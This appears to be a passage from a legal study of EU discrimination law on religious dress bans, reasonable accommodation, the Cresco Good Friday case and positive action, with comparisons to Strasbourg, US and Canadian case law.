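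Advocate General Anthony Collins had recommended a stricter test, under which Ans would have had to prove a genuine need for its rule, as private employers must. He saw little evidence of one, because the municipality had not shown serious community tensions or proselytising among its staff, and Belgian law did not prescribe exclusive neutrality. The CJEU did not adopt his test, but it told the Liège court to weigh freedom of religion and the ban on religious discrimination against the principle of neutrality, so a judge could still find that the rule went too far in OP's case.

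Cloots and Vrielink accuse the CJEU of applying double standards because it requires a drugstore chain to prove that it needs a neutrality policy but accepts a small town's wish to have one as sufficient. They also object that the Court largely ignored the evidence of direct discrimination. OP had produced photographs to show that colleagues continued to wear other signs after the new rule, and Ans had adopted the rule because she asked to wear a headscarf. Their objection about the photographs is strong, although the Liège court remained free to act on them. The timing of the rule might also help a claimant to argue, in line with *CHEZ*, that it was direct discrimination despite its neutral wording.

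The argument for treating public bodies differently is better than Cloots and Vrielink's comparison with a drugstore suggests. Citizens cannot take their business to another town hall, and a state may want to assure them that it favours no religion. That argument is convincing for an official who decides on benefits or permits at a counter, but much weaker for a lawyer whom the public does not see. The Court was also generous here but strict with the Greek police in *Kalliri*.

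The Liège court had also asked whether it mattered that the ban seemed to affect mostly women. The CJEU declared that question inadmissible, partly because the Liège court had asked only about Directive 2000/78, which does not cover sex discrimination. The CJEU had declined to consider the issue in *WABE and Müller* for the same reason. A national court could ask again under Directive 2006/54, and would have strong evidence of a disadvantage to women, at least in a case like IX's, where almost everyone affected was female.

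### A cross at British Airways

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Eweida and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013). Nadia Eweida, a Coptic Christian, worked at a British Airways check-in desk. The uniform code let Sikh men wear turbans and Muslim women wear headscarves, but did not allow a visible cross. In September 2006 the airline sent her home without pay because she refused to hide hers. She returned in February 2007, after the airline changed the code.

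The British courts rejected her claim of indirect discrimination because she had not shown that the code put Christians as a group at a disadvantage. In Strasbourg she could rely on freedom of religion, which belongs to each individual, so she did not need to find other Christians with the same problem. The judges ruled in her favour by five votes to two. The majority accepted that the airline had a legitimate interest in its corporate image but thought the British courts had given it too much weight. Her cross was discreet, other employees' turbans and headscarves had not harmed the brand, and the airline's change of policy showed that the ban had not been crucial.

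British Airways had offered Eweida an office job in which she could have worn the cross openly, and she had turned it down. That offer would have been a strong defence under paragraph 43 of *Achbita*. The Strasbourg judges treated the chance of another job as only one factor to weigh, and it was not enough to justify the ban.

The two courts also treat exceptions in opposite ways. The airline's exceptions for turbans and headscarves helped Eweida because they showed that it could allow one more. For the CJEU, exceptions make a neutrality policy inconsistent, and an employer can fix this by abolishing them. The CJEU nevertheless cited *Eweida* in *Achbita* to support the view that a company may care about its image.

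A woman who wears a headscarf might not succeed under *Eweida*, because a headscarf is harder to call discreet than the cross in that case. The same judgment rejected the claim of Shirley Chaplin, a nurse whose hospital had stopped her from wearing a cross on a chain because a patient might pull it or it might touch an open wound. The European Court of Human Rights is also lenient towards states that want a neutral public service. In *Ebrahimian v. France* (2015), it upheld a public hospital's decision not to renew the contract of a social worker who wore a headscarf. *OP* is therefore closer than *Achbita* to the Strasbourg case law.

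### Is the neutrality genuine?

Eleanor Sharpston, who had been the Advocate General in *Bougnaoui*, wrote an unofficial opinion on *WABE and Müller* after leaving the CJEU. She criticised the "false neutrality" of bans on visible signs, which place no burden on most employees but make a woman whose faith requires a headscarf choose between her religion and her job. In *Bougnaoui* she had advised employers and workers to look for a compromise together. If they could not find one, she thought the employer's interest in maximum profit should give way.

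Kokott, who advised the Court in *Achbita*, argued instead that an employee cannot leave her sex or skin colour at the door, but that an employer may expect her to moderate her religious practice at work. Sharpston answered that for a devout person religion is part of who she is and goes with her everywhere. The protected grounds do differ in this respect, since an employee can take off a headscarf but a woman who is 1.68 m tall cannot grow to meet a police height requirement. But the CJEU has held that the directive protects the practice of religion as well as belief, and that protection is worth little if an employer can always answer that the practice is optional.

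Neutrality rules also affect who can find work at all. Cloots and Vrielink count five cases before *OP* in which a private employer dismissed or refused to hire a Muslim woman over her headscarf. A woman who wears a headscarf can apply elsewhere if only one shop has such a rule, but she loses access to a large part of the labour market if most shops, schools and town halls have one. The case-by-case justification test does not measure that cumulative effect, which would be central if courts adopted Collins's idea of social inclusion.

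The best defence of the CJEU's approach starts with disagreement among European states. The Court has said that the directive left the Member States much of the task of reconciling religious freedom with other interests. French public employers have long banned religious signs, while the Swedish government supported OP's claim of direct discrimination. A single European answer would override one tradition or the other. The Court has also refused to let employers simply act on customers' prejudices, and private employers now need evidence for a policy that *Achbita* let them adopt almost at will.

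Differences between member states do less to justify the discretion that *OP* gave to local authorities. In its opinions on several bills, Belgium's Council of State had rejected a ban on religious signs for all public employees regardless of their duties. Some Belgian municipalities let staff wear such signs even when they deal with the public. The employee in *OP* could have worn a headscarf while doing the same legal work for one of those municipalities.

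Her case also shows how far the law has moved from *Prais*. Prais lost because she had not told the Council about her religious needs before it fixed the date. OP told Ans two weeks before she wanted to wear the headscarf, and the municipality prohibited it within those two weeks.

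## Does the ban on indirect discrimination contain a general duty to accommodate?

Some lawyers argue that an employee who needs Saturdays off for religious reasons can do without a right like the one in Article 5, because the ban on indirect discrimination already obliges her employer to accommodate her. They reason as follows:

1. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.
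2. The rule is not necessary if another measure would achieve the same aim with less harm to the group.
3. An exception to the rule, or a small change in it, is often such a measure.
4. An employer who refuses the exception without good reason is therefore applying an unnecessary rule, which is indirect discrimination.

In the British case *Fugler v MacMillan–London Hair Studios*, a hair salon did not let staff take leave on Saturdays, its busiest day. Mr Fugler, who was Jewish, asked for one Saturday off to observe Yom Kippur, and the salon refused. The employment tribunal found that the rule disadvantaged Jewish people and that the refusal was unjustified, because the salon had not considered other ways to cover that Saturday.

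The necessity test is settled law. The dispute is about how often an exception serves the aim equally well and what counts as a good reason for refusing one.

### Where the argument comes from

Advocate General Poiares Maduro gave the best-known judicial statement of the idea in point 19 of his Opinion in *Coleman* (2008). He described the ban on direct discrimination as exclusionary, because it keeps certain grounds out of an employer's reasoning, and the ban on indirect discrimination as inclusionary, because it obliges employers to "take into account and accommodate the needs of individuals with certain characteristics". In his view, employers must design their policies so that they do not burden a group excessively compared with other people.

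Poiares Maduro drew this contrast as an aside, to answer an argument by the British government in a case about direct discrimination and harassment. The CJEU did not repeat it in its judgment. His wording also goes further than the directive, because he compared the burden on one group with that on others and did not mention that an employer may have a good reason for the difference.

Bribosia, Ringelheim and Rorive (2010), in *Reasonable Accommodation for Religious Minorities*, asked whether a duty to accommodate follows from the ban on religious discrimination or whether legislators would have to create one. Ringelheim (2011), in *Religion, Diversity and the Workplace*, explained how it might follow. If a rule must be the least restrictive way to achieve its aim, an employer should consider alternatives before adopting it, including exceptions for individuals. For example, hygiene or a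 company's image may justify a uniform, but not a ban on wearing a headscarf with it if the headscarf would harm neither. Ringelheim considered the question unsettled. Howard (2013), in *Reasonable accommodation of religion and other discrimination grounds in EU law*, concluded that no separate duty is needed because the justification test already contains one.

They had good reason to look to discrimination law, because the right to religious freedom had given workers very little protection. In 1981 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court in Strasbourg, considered the case of a Muslim teacher in London who wanted 45 minutes off on Fridays to pray at a mosque. It found no interference with his religious freedom, because he had accepted the timetable in his contract and was free to resign. It also compared him only with teachers from other religious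 minorities, although the official holidays already suited Christians. Under the ban on indirect discrimination, the school may have to justify such a timetable, even though it is a neutral rule.

### What courts have done with it

Howard gives examples from national decisions in her chapter of Cuypers and Vrielink's *Equal is not Enough* (2016). A Dutch municipal swimming pool turned away someone in a burkini, a swimsuit that covers the body and hair. The pool argued that fully covered swimmers would make others uneasy and make it harder to pick out the attendant, who stood out by being fully dressed. The Dutch Equal Treatment Commission answered that the attendant could wear a distinctive colour or a logo. In Sweden, a college excluded a trainee pre-school teacher who wore a niqab, a veil that covers the face, because teachers could not read her expression. The Equality Ombudsman opposed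 a general ban, and the two sides found a solution in which the student sat at the front, with the male students behind her, and took off the niqab.

Employers can also win such cases. In *Azmi*, a British school let a teaching assistant wear a niqab except when working with children. It imposed this limit only after observing two of her lessons, in which the children looked for visual cues and her speech was less clear. The tribunal held that the limit was justified, partly because the school had tried hard to accommodate her.

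These decisions show that national bodies sometimes reason as Howard suggests. They are weaker evidence that EU law requires this reasoning, and the swimming pool case was outside the scope of Directive 2000/78. They also leave unclear whether an employer must grant a workable exception or only consider one. Howard argues that discrimination should not count as justified if the employer made no attempt to accommodate. But the directive's test is whether the rule is necessary, so an employer who never considered an exception could still win if none would have worked. In practice such an employer has a weak case, because it bears the burden of proof and has no evidence about the alternatives.

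The European Court of Human Rights has moved in the same direction without committing itself. In *Jakóbski v. Poland* (2010), it held that a prison had to provide meat-free meals for a Buddhist prisoner, because it was not persuaded that this would disrupt the prison. Two years later, in *Francesco Sessa v. Italy*, a Jewish lawyer complained that both dates a court had offered for a hearing fell on Jewish festivals. He lost by four votes to three. The dissenting judges thought the Italian court could easily have accommodated him and that proportionality required it to choose the least restrictive option. In the British Supreme Court, Lady Hale read the later *Eweida* judgment as making the scope for accommodation "part of the proportionality assessment, at least in some cases".

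### Who pays for the exception?

The argument for an implied duty is strongest when an exception costs nothing. If a colleague had been happy to swap shifts with Fugler, the salon would have had just as many stylists that Saturday. Suppose instead that nobody will swap, but the salon can hire a temporary stylist for £100 more than it saves on Fugler's wages. A duty like the one in Article 5 would probably require the salon to pay the extra £100 if he needed the day off because of a disability, but it is less clear whether the ban on indirect discrimination would require it to pay.

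Howard considers the two tests very similar because both balance the employer's interests against the worker's. But under the necessity test, an employer rarely has to accept a less effective alternative, and in *Achbita* the CJEU did not require the employer to take on any additional burden. On that approach, the salon could refuse to pay the £100.

Alidadi (2021) points out in *Divergent Stepping-Stones Towards Equality* that cost is an express defence to a request for reasonable accommodation, but an employer cannot justify indirect discrimination merely because it would lose money. Mulder cites three sex discrimination cases, *Roks*, *Steinicke* and *Hill and Stapleton*, in which the CJEU held that budgetary concerns cannot themselves be the aim of a discriminatory measure. If the salon's only legitimate aim is to have enough stylists, a temporary stylist serves it as well as Fugler does.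 The refusal would then be unnecessary however much the temporary stylist costs, and the implied duty would be stricter than Article 5, which limits the burden on the employer.

Courts are unlikely to go that far, because an employer can usually describe its aim as running the business efficiently, and a more expensive alternative serves that aim less well. Much therefore depends on how narrowly a court defines the aim. If no temporary stylist is available, even the narrow definition does not help Fugler, because his absence would leave the salon short of staff. A duty modelled on Article 5 could still help him, since losing one stylist for one day is a small burden. Giving a Seventh-day Adventist every Saturday off would be a much larger one.

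### When there is nothing to accommodate

Tobler thinks that Poiares Maduro was right "only to a certain extent". She agrees that an employer may have to change working hours or conditions that it cannot justify. But in a pay case the remedy is the same pay. When Bilka had to admit part-timers to its pension scheme, it stopped treating them worse than full-timers, but it made no allowance for any difference between the two groups.

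Statistics can lead to a similar result. As Mulder points out, they may show a disadvantage that nobody can explain. Suppose that men and women with equally good records sit a promotion test, and far fewer women pass. An employer that cannot justify the test must drop or change it, but does not have to identify any need that women have and men lack.

Both points are compatible with an implied duty, because the argument for it requires only that an exception is *often* a less harmful alternative. The argument applies best to rules about working time, dress and employers' tests. The duty can be called "general" in the sense that it could arise on any protected ground, but not every successful claim leads to an accommodation.

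The implied duty also ends once a court finds a rule justified. A disabled worker can still rely on Article 5, but a religious worker has no further claim under the directive.

### A group's disadvantage and one person's need

The ban on indirect discrimination protects people who share a characteristic, whereas an employer owes reasonable accommodation to a particular person. An indirect discrimination claim can therefore fail if the claimant's religious practice is unusual. The English Court of Appeal rejected Nadia Eweida's claim about her cross because it read "persons" in the British rules and the directive as meaning more than one person.

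Howard replies that the directive requires only that a rule "would put" persons at a disadvantage, so a court may consider other people the rule could affect, even if none of them works for the employer. She adds that most religious practices have more than one follower, and that the directive does not specify how large the affected group must be. Accommodation can also be made for a group. Many countries require service providers to anticipate the needs of disabled people, for example by building a ramp before a wheelchair user arrives.

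Mulder's discussion of *London Underground Ltd v Edwards* supports part of this reply. London Underground introduced a flexible roster for its train operators. All 2,023 men and 20 of the 21 women could comply with it. The exception was Ms Edwards, a single mother. The English courts nevertheless found a disadvantage to women, relying partly on the common knowledge that single parents are more often women. The small number of women in the job suggested that the working conditions kept others out. The employer had to take account of Edwards's needs, but for a reason that applied to single mothers in general.

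Mulder therefore describes the resulting duties as similar to reasonable accommodation, but structural. An employer must adapt its rules to the typical needs of a group, even if it does not assess each person's needs. That can achieve more than an individual exception. After *Kalliri*, Greece could not satisfy the law by admitting one woman of 1.68 m while keeping the height limit for everyone else. But a structural duty is less useful to someone whose needs differ from her group's. Alidadi quotes the legal scholar Lisa Waddington's observation that group comparisons rarely reveal disadvantages that depend on one person's circumstances.

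### Why does the directive mention only disability?

The Council wrote a duty to accommodate only for disability, and the natural inference is that it chose to limit the duty to disability. The definition of indirect discrimination supports this inference. It contains a separate provision on accommodation, which also covers only disability and would add little if objective justification already included a full duty to accommodate.

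One argument for a general duty relies on the opening words of Article 5, which describe accommodation as a way "to guarantee compliance with the principle of equal treatment". Ringelheim reports that several scholars see the duty as an expression of a more general principle that employers should make allowance for the needs of socially excluded groups. The wording of Article 5 shows that the Council saw accommodation as part of equality, but the same sentence limits the duty to people with disabilities.

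A better answer is that Article 5 has a purpose even if the ban on indirect discrimination implies a weaker duty to accommodate on grounds other than disability. The Council may have wanted to give only disabled people the stronger, individual right and leave everyone else protected by the necessity test. This answer allows for an implied duty but weakens Howard's claim that no separate duty is needed.

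Some Member States have gone further than the directive. According to Howard, Bulgaria, Poland and Spain have recognised a limited right to religious accommodation at work, and a Flemish decree of 2002 allows workers who are not disabled to claim reasonable adjustments.

In *Bervidi*, the CJEU extended Article 5 to the parents of disabled children, partly because the ban on indirect discrimination would otherwise be less effective. The same reasoning could apply to a Jewish employee, because if a court finds her rota justified, the ban does not help her unless she has a right to an exception. But in *Bervidi* the Court could build on Article 5 and the UN disability convention, and there is no equivalent of either for religion. And if the ban already contained a full duty to accommodate, the Court would not have needed to extend Article 5 to help the carer. *Bervidi* is therefore a better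 argument for creating a wider duty than for Howard's view that the ban already contains one.

### Would a written duty serve workers better?

In *Reasonable Accommodations for Religion and Belief*, Alidadi (2012) argued that a written duty to accommodate would add to religious workers' protection. They would no longer need to prove that a rule disadvantages a group, so more requests would be considered on their merits. A common European rule would also reduce the differences between Member States, some of which accept religious dress and holidays at work much more readily than others.

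In her 2021 essay, she added that indirect discrimination is too difficult a concept for everyday use. She had taught it to law students in Leuven, but their answers showed considerable confusion when an exam asked them to explain it and give a religious example. Yet personnel managers and trade union representatives have to apply it without legal training. In 2014 the European Commission reported concerns in some Member States that even national courts did not understand the concept well.

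Alidadi also thinks that a worker who asks for an accommodation is more likely to reach an agreement than one who alleges discrimination. She cites a Dutch dispute about a headscarf at a call centre. A member of the equality body that handled it recalled that the accusation greatly offended the employer, and that those involved became too angry to think creatively about solutions. This is only one anecdote, and Alidadi accepts that the choice of words matters little once someone has brought a legal claim. Her point about group disadvantage is stronger, because it concerns workers who lose under the present law.

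Waddington, among others, has doubted the value of a written duty because it could cause confusion when the law already bans direct and indirect discrimination. Another risk is that employers will grant exceptions and leave the rule in place. If a shop lets one cashier wear a headscarf but keeps its ban, other Muslim women may never apply. Gwen Brodsky and Shelagh Day made a similar criticism of Canadian law in 1996. Alidadi acknowledges this risk and wants a duty to accommodate to complement the ban on indirect discrimination, which can be used to remove the rule itself.

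### The United States wrote the duty into statute

American lawyers faced the same question in the 1960s. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned religious discrimination at work but did not mention accommodation. In its 1967 guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the ban, interpreted the ban as implying a duty to accommodate. Some courts disagreed. In *Dewey v. Reynolds Metals Co.* (1970), a federal appeals court ruled against an employee who had refused to work on Sundays, and an evenly divided Supreme Court left the ruling in place. In 1972 Congress amended the statute to require employers to accommodate religious practice unless this would cause "undue hardship" to the business.

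*Dewey*'s refusal to infer a duty to accommodate is limited guidance for Europe, because the appeals court ruled a year before *Griggs* established that Title VII also covers neutral rules with discriminatory effects. The European argument depends on a ban on such rules.

Putting the duty in a statute did not settle how much an employer had to spend. In *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), which concerned an airline employee who kept a Saturday Sabbath, the Supreme Court treated anything more than a minimal cost as undue hardship. American employers could therefore refuse many requests for decades. Under *Hardison*, the salon could probably have refused to spend £100 on a temporary stylist, just as it could under the approach in *Achbita*. The Supreme Court changed course only in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays. An employer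 must now show that the burden would be substantial in the context of its business.

### Canada built the duty into justification

Canada's Supreme Court inferred the duty in *O'Malley* (1985). O'Malley, a Seventh-day Adventist, worked for the retailer Simpsons-Sears, which required its full-time sales staff to work some Saturdays. The Ontario human rights statute did not expressly require accommodation, but the Court held that a right to equal treatment would mean little to her without it. An employer therefore had to take reasonable steps to accommodate an employee's religion, up to the point of undue interference with its business or undue expense. The employee had to accommodate the employer to some extent too. Simpsons-Sears lost because it had produced no evidence of hardship.

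The Court faced a simpler text than the CJEU does. Ontario's legislators had not written any duty to accommodate, so nobody could argue that they had deliberately confined it to disability. In 1998 Canada's federal legislature settled the question for federal law by adding a duty to accommodate to the Canadian Human Rights Act. The duty applies to all the Act's protected grounds, including sex, age and family status.

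*O'Malley* left the employer's rule in place and required only an exception for the worker. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in 1999 in a case about Tawney Meiorin, who had fought forest fires in British Columbia for three years. The province introduced a fitness test that required firefighters to run 2.5 km in 11 minutes. Her best time in four attempts was 49.4 seconds too slow, and she lost her job although her work had been satisfactory. Between 65% and 70% of male applicants passed the test on their first attempt, compared with 35% of female applicants.

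*Meiorin* set out a single test for direct and indirect discrimination. An employer must show that it adopted its standard for a purpose connected to the job and in the honest belief that the standard was necessary. It must also show that the standard is reasonably necessary, meaning that it could not accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship. The province could not show this. The researchers who designed the fitness test had measured the performance of experienced firefighters, most of them men, but had not established the minimum that the work required. They also had not examined whether men and women needed the same aerobic capacity to do the job safely. The Court restored an arbitrator's order that gave Meiorin her job back.

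The judges abandoned the older approach because a court that asks only whether an employer can make an exception for one worker may never ask why the rule suits men better. After *Meiorin*, employers must consider differences between groups and individuals when they design a standard. Poiares Maduro described something close to this nine years later, but without the defined limit that *Meiorin* places on what employers must bear.

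A European court would probably also have doubted the Canadian test, because the province had little evidence that the job required it. The two approaches differ when an employer has better evidence. Suppose a fire service shows that its running test predicts performance well, but a longer assessment with real equipment would predict it almost as well at a modest extra cost. Under the usual EU approach, the service can argue that the alternative is less effective and keep its running test, whereas under *Meiorin* it would have to show that the alternative would cause undue hardship.

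The CJEU could adopt the Canadian reading, since the directives require only that the means be "appropriate and necessary". It would have to accept that a rule can be unnecessary even if the alternative is somewhat worse for the employer, and explain why Article 5 sets out a similar duty for disability alone. It has not recognised such a duty for any other ground.

### The proposal for a wider directive

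The EU legislature has been considering a wider equality directive since 2 July 2008, when the European Commission proposed to extend protection against discrimination on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond employment, to areas such as education, social protection, and goods and services. Tobler notes that the proposal would expressly classify the denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination. But the Council can adopt it only by unanimous vote under Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as Commissioner Hadja Lahbib reminded members of the European Parliament (*MEPs debate proposed withdrawal of Horizontal Anti-Discrimination Directive*).

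In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. According to a note by the Council of the EU, nine Member States asked it that month to reconsider, and 13 did so in March. Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025) reported in July that the Commission had revived the proposal. In a letter to ministers, the Commission explained that the Parliament and a large majority of Member States supported the proposal, and that it was among the priority files in the 2026 work programme.

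The proposal needs unanimity in the Council, so support from a large majority is not enough. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, hoped to bring it before ministers on 1 December. EPR, a network of service providers for disabled people, reported in *Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU fails to draft a new compromise* that reservations by three Member States had made unanimity impossible. An earlier EPR notice named Germany, Czechia and Italy as the main opponents of the existing text. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy, discusses a way forward through "enhanced cooperation", under which at least nine Member States would adopt the rules among themselves.

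If the proposal were adopted, the deaf woman whose bank refuses her a loan would have a claim under EU law. The proposal would not help an employee who needs Saturdays off, because it concerns areas outside employment and its duty of reasonable accommodation, like the one in Article 5, covers only people with disabilities.

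## Can accommodating one group be unlawful discrimination against another?

An employer who accommodates one worker's religion or disability may face a complaint from a colleague who wanted the same advantage. Whether the complaint succeeds depends largely on how the employer words the change. Suppose a warehouse runs a Saturday shift that its Jewish employees cannot work. It could let everyone choose between Saturday and Sunday, excuse anyone whose religion forbids work on Saturdays (a need-based exception), or excuse its Jewish employees (a group exception).

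Any of these changes would help the Jewish employees, but the group exception uses a protected ground to decide who must come in. A Seventh-day Adventist who also rests on Saturdays would get nothing, and could claim that the warehouse treats him less favourably because he is not Jewish. That is a claim of direct discrimination, so the warehouse could not rely on objective justification and would need an exception written into the legislation.

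### A holiday for members of four churches

The CJEU dealt with a group exception in *Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019). Austrian law gave all employees 13 public holidays, 11 of them linked to Christianity. Good Friday was a fourteenth, but only for Old Catholics, United Methodists and members of two Evangelical churches, one Lutheran and one Reformed. Employees who worked on a public holiday received double pay. Markus Achatzi, who had no religion, worked for the detective agency Cresco on Good Friday in 2015 and received his normal wage. He sued for the extra €109.09.

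The law clearly distinguished between employees by religion, but it was less clear whether Achatzi's situation was comparable to that of a church member. *Religious holidays for the non-religious?*, a case note on the judgment, sets out the competing views. Austria wanted to compare church members only with other people for whom Good Friday was the most important religious festival, which would have left Achatzi without a claim. The European Commission would have included anyone with an important festival that the 13 holidays did not cover. That would have let a Muslim who wanted time off for Eid complain, but not an atheist.

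The CJEU instead compared church members with all other employees who worked on Good Friday. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-193/17 Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019), explains that employees qualified by formally belonging to a church and did not have to perform any religious duty. A Methodist who spent the day gardening was in the same position as an atheist who wanted the day off to garden. The double pay had even less to do with religious practice. Advocate General Michal Bobek could not see how "being paid double one's wages for not worshipping on Good Friday" protected freedom of worship.

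The case note argues that even an unpaid day off would have been discriminatory. A church member with no interest in Good Friday would still have had a right to the day off, while a believer from another church who wanted to observe Good Friday would not.

### Why the law failed as an accommodation of religious need

Two exceptions in Directive 2000/78 might have justified the law. Article 2(5) allows measures necessary to protect the rights and freedoms of others, including freedom of religion. Article 7(1) allows positive action, meaning specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground.

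The CJEU rejected both defences because of how Austria treated everyone else. Employees of other faiths whose festivals fell on working days had no extra holiday. Their employers owed them a duty of care, under which they could obtain enough time off to perform certain rites. If that was enough to protect a Muslim's freedom of religion, a Methodist did not need 24 hours off. The law also treated people with comparable religious duties differently. (The Austrian Supreme Court had described time off for other believers as dependent on their employers' goodwill, so the right that the CJEU used as its benchmark may have been a weak one.)

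This reasoning compares the four churches with other minorities, not with the Catholic majority. Catholics have the whole of Corpus Christi off without having to ask or go to Mass, so Austria could fairly say that it was giving small churches something the majority already had, but it did so for only four churches. The legal scholar Kristin Henrard reads the judgment as allowing states to recognise the holidays of religious minorities, as long as they do not favour one minority alone.

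McCrea (2019) concludes in *You're all individuals!* that any privilege for religious people must be tailored to the specific extra burden they face. He asks whether a state could still give time off to Muslims who never go to a mosque but want to spend Eid with their families. An exception limited to religious rites is easier to defend, but it would not help these Muslims.

### What the employer owed everyone else

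Until Austria changed its law, private employers had to give their other employees Good Friday off too, if they asked beforehand. An employer who refused the request owed the employee holiday pay for working that day. The CJEU based this duty on Article 21 of the Charter, which a worker can invoke against a private employer. Lawyers call the result levelling up, because those a law leaves out receive the same advantage as those it favours.

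Bobek thought Achatzi should seek damages from the state, because Cresco had only obeyed a binding law and gained nothing from it. That would have been fairer to the employer, but few workers would sue a government over €109.

Achatzi still did not win outright. *No additional public holiday pay for working on Good Friday* (Eichmeyer and Andréewitch, 2019) reports that the Austrian Supreme Court sent his case back to the court of first instance to establish whether he had asked for the day off. He had little reason to request a holiday that the law denied him. Vivien Prais faced a similar difficulty when the CJEU expected her to warn the Council about a Jewish festival before she knew the date of the Council's exam.

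The Austrian legislature then levelled down by abolishing the Good Friday holiday in early 2019, while keeping the holidays linked to Catholicism. It also gave every employee a "personal holiday", one day of their normal annual leave that they can fix without their employer's consent. Members of the four churches therefore lost a day off and nobody gained one, but a Muslim or Jewish employee can now insist on having a festival off, which the old law did not allow. The churches challenged the change, but the Austrian Constitutional Court (2020) held their complaint inadmissible because they had no right to a particular public holiday.

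### When may an employer prefer women?

The CJEU worked out the limits of positive action mainly in cases about jobs for women. In Bremen, Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann were the last two candidates for a post as section manager in the parks department. According to Brems (1995), in *Case Law*, the management wanted to promote Kalanke, but after the staff committee objected, Glissmann was given priority. A Bremen law required this where a woman was equally qualified and women were under-represented. In *Kalanke* (1995), the CJEU held that "absolute and unconditional priority" for women went too far. Such a rule goes beyond promoting equal opportunities and imposes equal representation, the result those opportunities are supposed to produce.

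Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the CJEU accepted a softer rule. Marschall, a teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia, had applied for promotion, but the authority intended to appoint an equally qualified woman because fewer women than men held posts in that career bracket. The rule favoured the woman in such cases unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court held that such a rule is lawful if it guarantees an objective assessment of each candidate, using criteria that do not discriminate against women. It reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have the same chances, because employers may hold prejudices about women's careers.

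Glissmann and the woman preferred to Marschall were both as well qualified as their rivals. The saving clause in Marschall's case meant that sex could break the tie only after the employer had considered everything else about the candidates. In *Badeck* (2000), the CJEU applied the same condition to targets for women in the public service of Hesse. It also allowed Hesse to reserve half of certain training places for women, which improves their chances of qualifying for a job but does not guarantee them one.

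The Swedish rules in *Abrahamsson* (2000) gave certain professorships to a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex, even over a better-qualified rival, unless the gap in merit was so large that the appointment would not be objective. The University of Gothenburg appointed a woman although the selection board had rated a male candidate more highly. The CJEU held that the rules were unlawful because they ultimately made the choice depend on sex and were also disproportionate.

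### Is positive action part of equality or an exception to it?

In *Kalanke*, the CJEU treated positive action as an exception to each person's right to equal treatment and interpreted it strictly. It took a different tone in *Milkova* (2017). Petya Milkova, who had a mental illness, was a civil servant at Bulgaria's privatisation agency and lost her post when the agency cut its staff from 105 to 65. Under Bulgarian law, employers needed the labour inspectorate's permission to dismiss an ordinary employee with such an illness, but not to dismiss a civil servant with one.

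The CJEU held that favouring disabled people in this way helps achieve the aim of Directive 2000/78, which is to put equal treatment into effect. Article 7(2), which concerns disability, allows states to take such measures to achieve "substantive, rather than formal, equality". On that view, special protection for disabled workers is a way of achieving equality, so it does not have to be justified as a departure from it.

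The judgment is weaker authority for positive action in general. No one without a disability had complained about the protection. Milkova wanted it for herself, and the Court found that the Bulgarian law distinguished between people by their type of employment, not by disability. The Court also did not say it was abandoning its strict approach to preferences for women. Two years later, in *Cresco*, it required positive action for religious groups to be proportionate and to respect equal treatment as far as possible.

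*Milkova* also limits positive action, even for disabled people. Bulgaria was free not to protect them against dismissal, but if it did, it had to respect the general principle of equal treatment. The requirement to get permission before dismissing them existed to protect workers' health, so the type of contract seemed a poor reason to exclude civil servants, especially as the agency employed both civil servants and other employees. The CJEU told the Bulgarian court to check whether other rules gave civil servants equivalent protection. If they did not, and Bulgaria could not justify the difference, the court had to extend the permission requirement to civil servants.

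### Could Greece have kept separate height limits?

Before 2003, the Greek police required men to be at least 1.70 m tall and women at least 1.65 m. In *Kalliri*, the CJEU used separate limits like these as evidence against a single limit for both sexes, but it did not rule on whether separate limits are lawful, because the Greek court had not asked.

Supporters of separate height limits for men and women can argue that the sexes differ in height and that unlike cases call for different treatment. A state that bases each limit on the heights of the sex concerned no longer uses men's bodies as the standard for women. It can also describe a lower limit for women as positive action in an occupation that employs few women. Such a limit lets women enter a competition but does not give them a job, so it resembles the training places in *Badeck* more than the automatic promotion in *Kalanke*.

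The main objection to separate height limits is that they discriminate directly against some men. About one young Greek man in ten is between 1.65 m and 1.70 m tall, on the height distributions assumed earlier. The police would reject these men but accept women of the same height. They could hardly call 1.70 m a genuine occupational requirement for men if women who are 1.65 m tall do the same job.

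The argument about unlike cases does not answer this objection. In *Milkova*, the CJEU explained that whether two situations are comparable depends on the aim of the rule. If the aim is to find people who can make arrests, a man and a woman who are both 1.67 m tall are comparable, and the height of other men is irrelevant. Positive action is a better defence, but the police could help women just as much by lowering the limit for everyone. Separate limits are therefore probably unlawful, although the CJEU has not decided the point. Separate cut-offs for men and women in software raise the same issue.

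An ability test with one pass mark for everyone avoids direct discrimination against men, because a man who fails cannot say that he would have passed as a woman. If far fewer women than men pass, the test may indirectly discriminate against women, but the police can try to justify it.

Separate pass marks would again treat people differently by sex. They are easier to defend if the test is meant to measure general fitness, because the same running time can reflect different levels of fitness in men and women. They are much harder to defend if the test measures a task such as dragging an injured person to safety, because the task requires the same strength from everyone.

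### Which form of accommodation carries the least legal risk?

Relaxing a rule for everyone is the safest option. It does not distinguish between people on a protected ground, and no colleague can complain of being left out. The new rule could still disadvantage a protected group, as an ability test might, but the employer could try to justify it. But a change for everyone may cost more or, like Austria's personal holiday, give each person less.

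A need-based exception carries more risk, because the need may be "inextricably linked" to a protected ground. Only a religious person has a religious duty to rest on Saturdays, so a colleague who wants Saturdays free for football might claim direct discrimination, but would probably lose. One point against the law in *Cresco* was that church members did not have to perform any religious duty, which suggests that people with such a duty may be in a different situation from people without one. An employer can reduce the risk further by also excusing staff for other serious reasons, such as caring for a relative.

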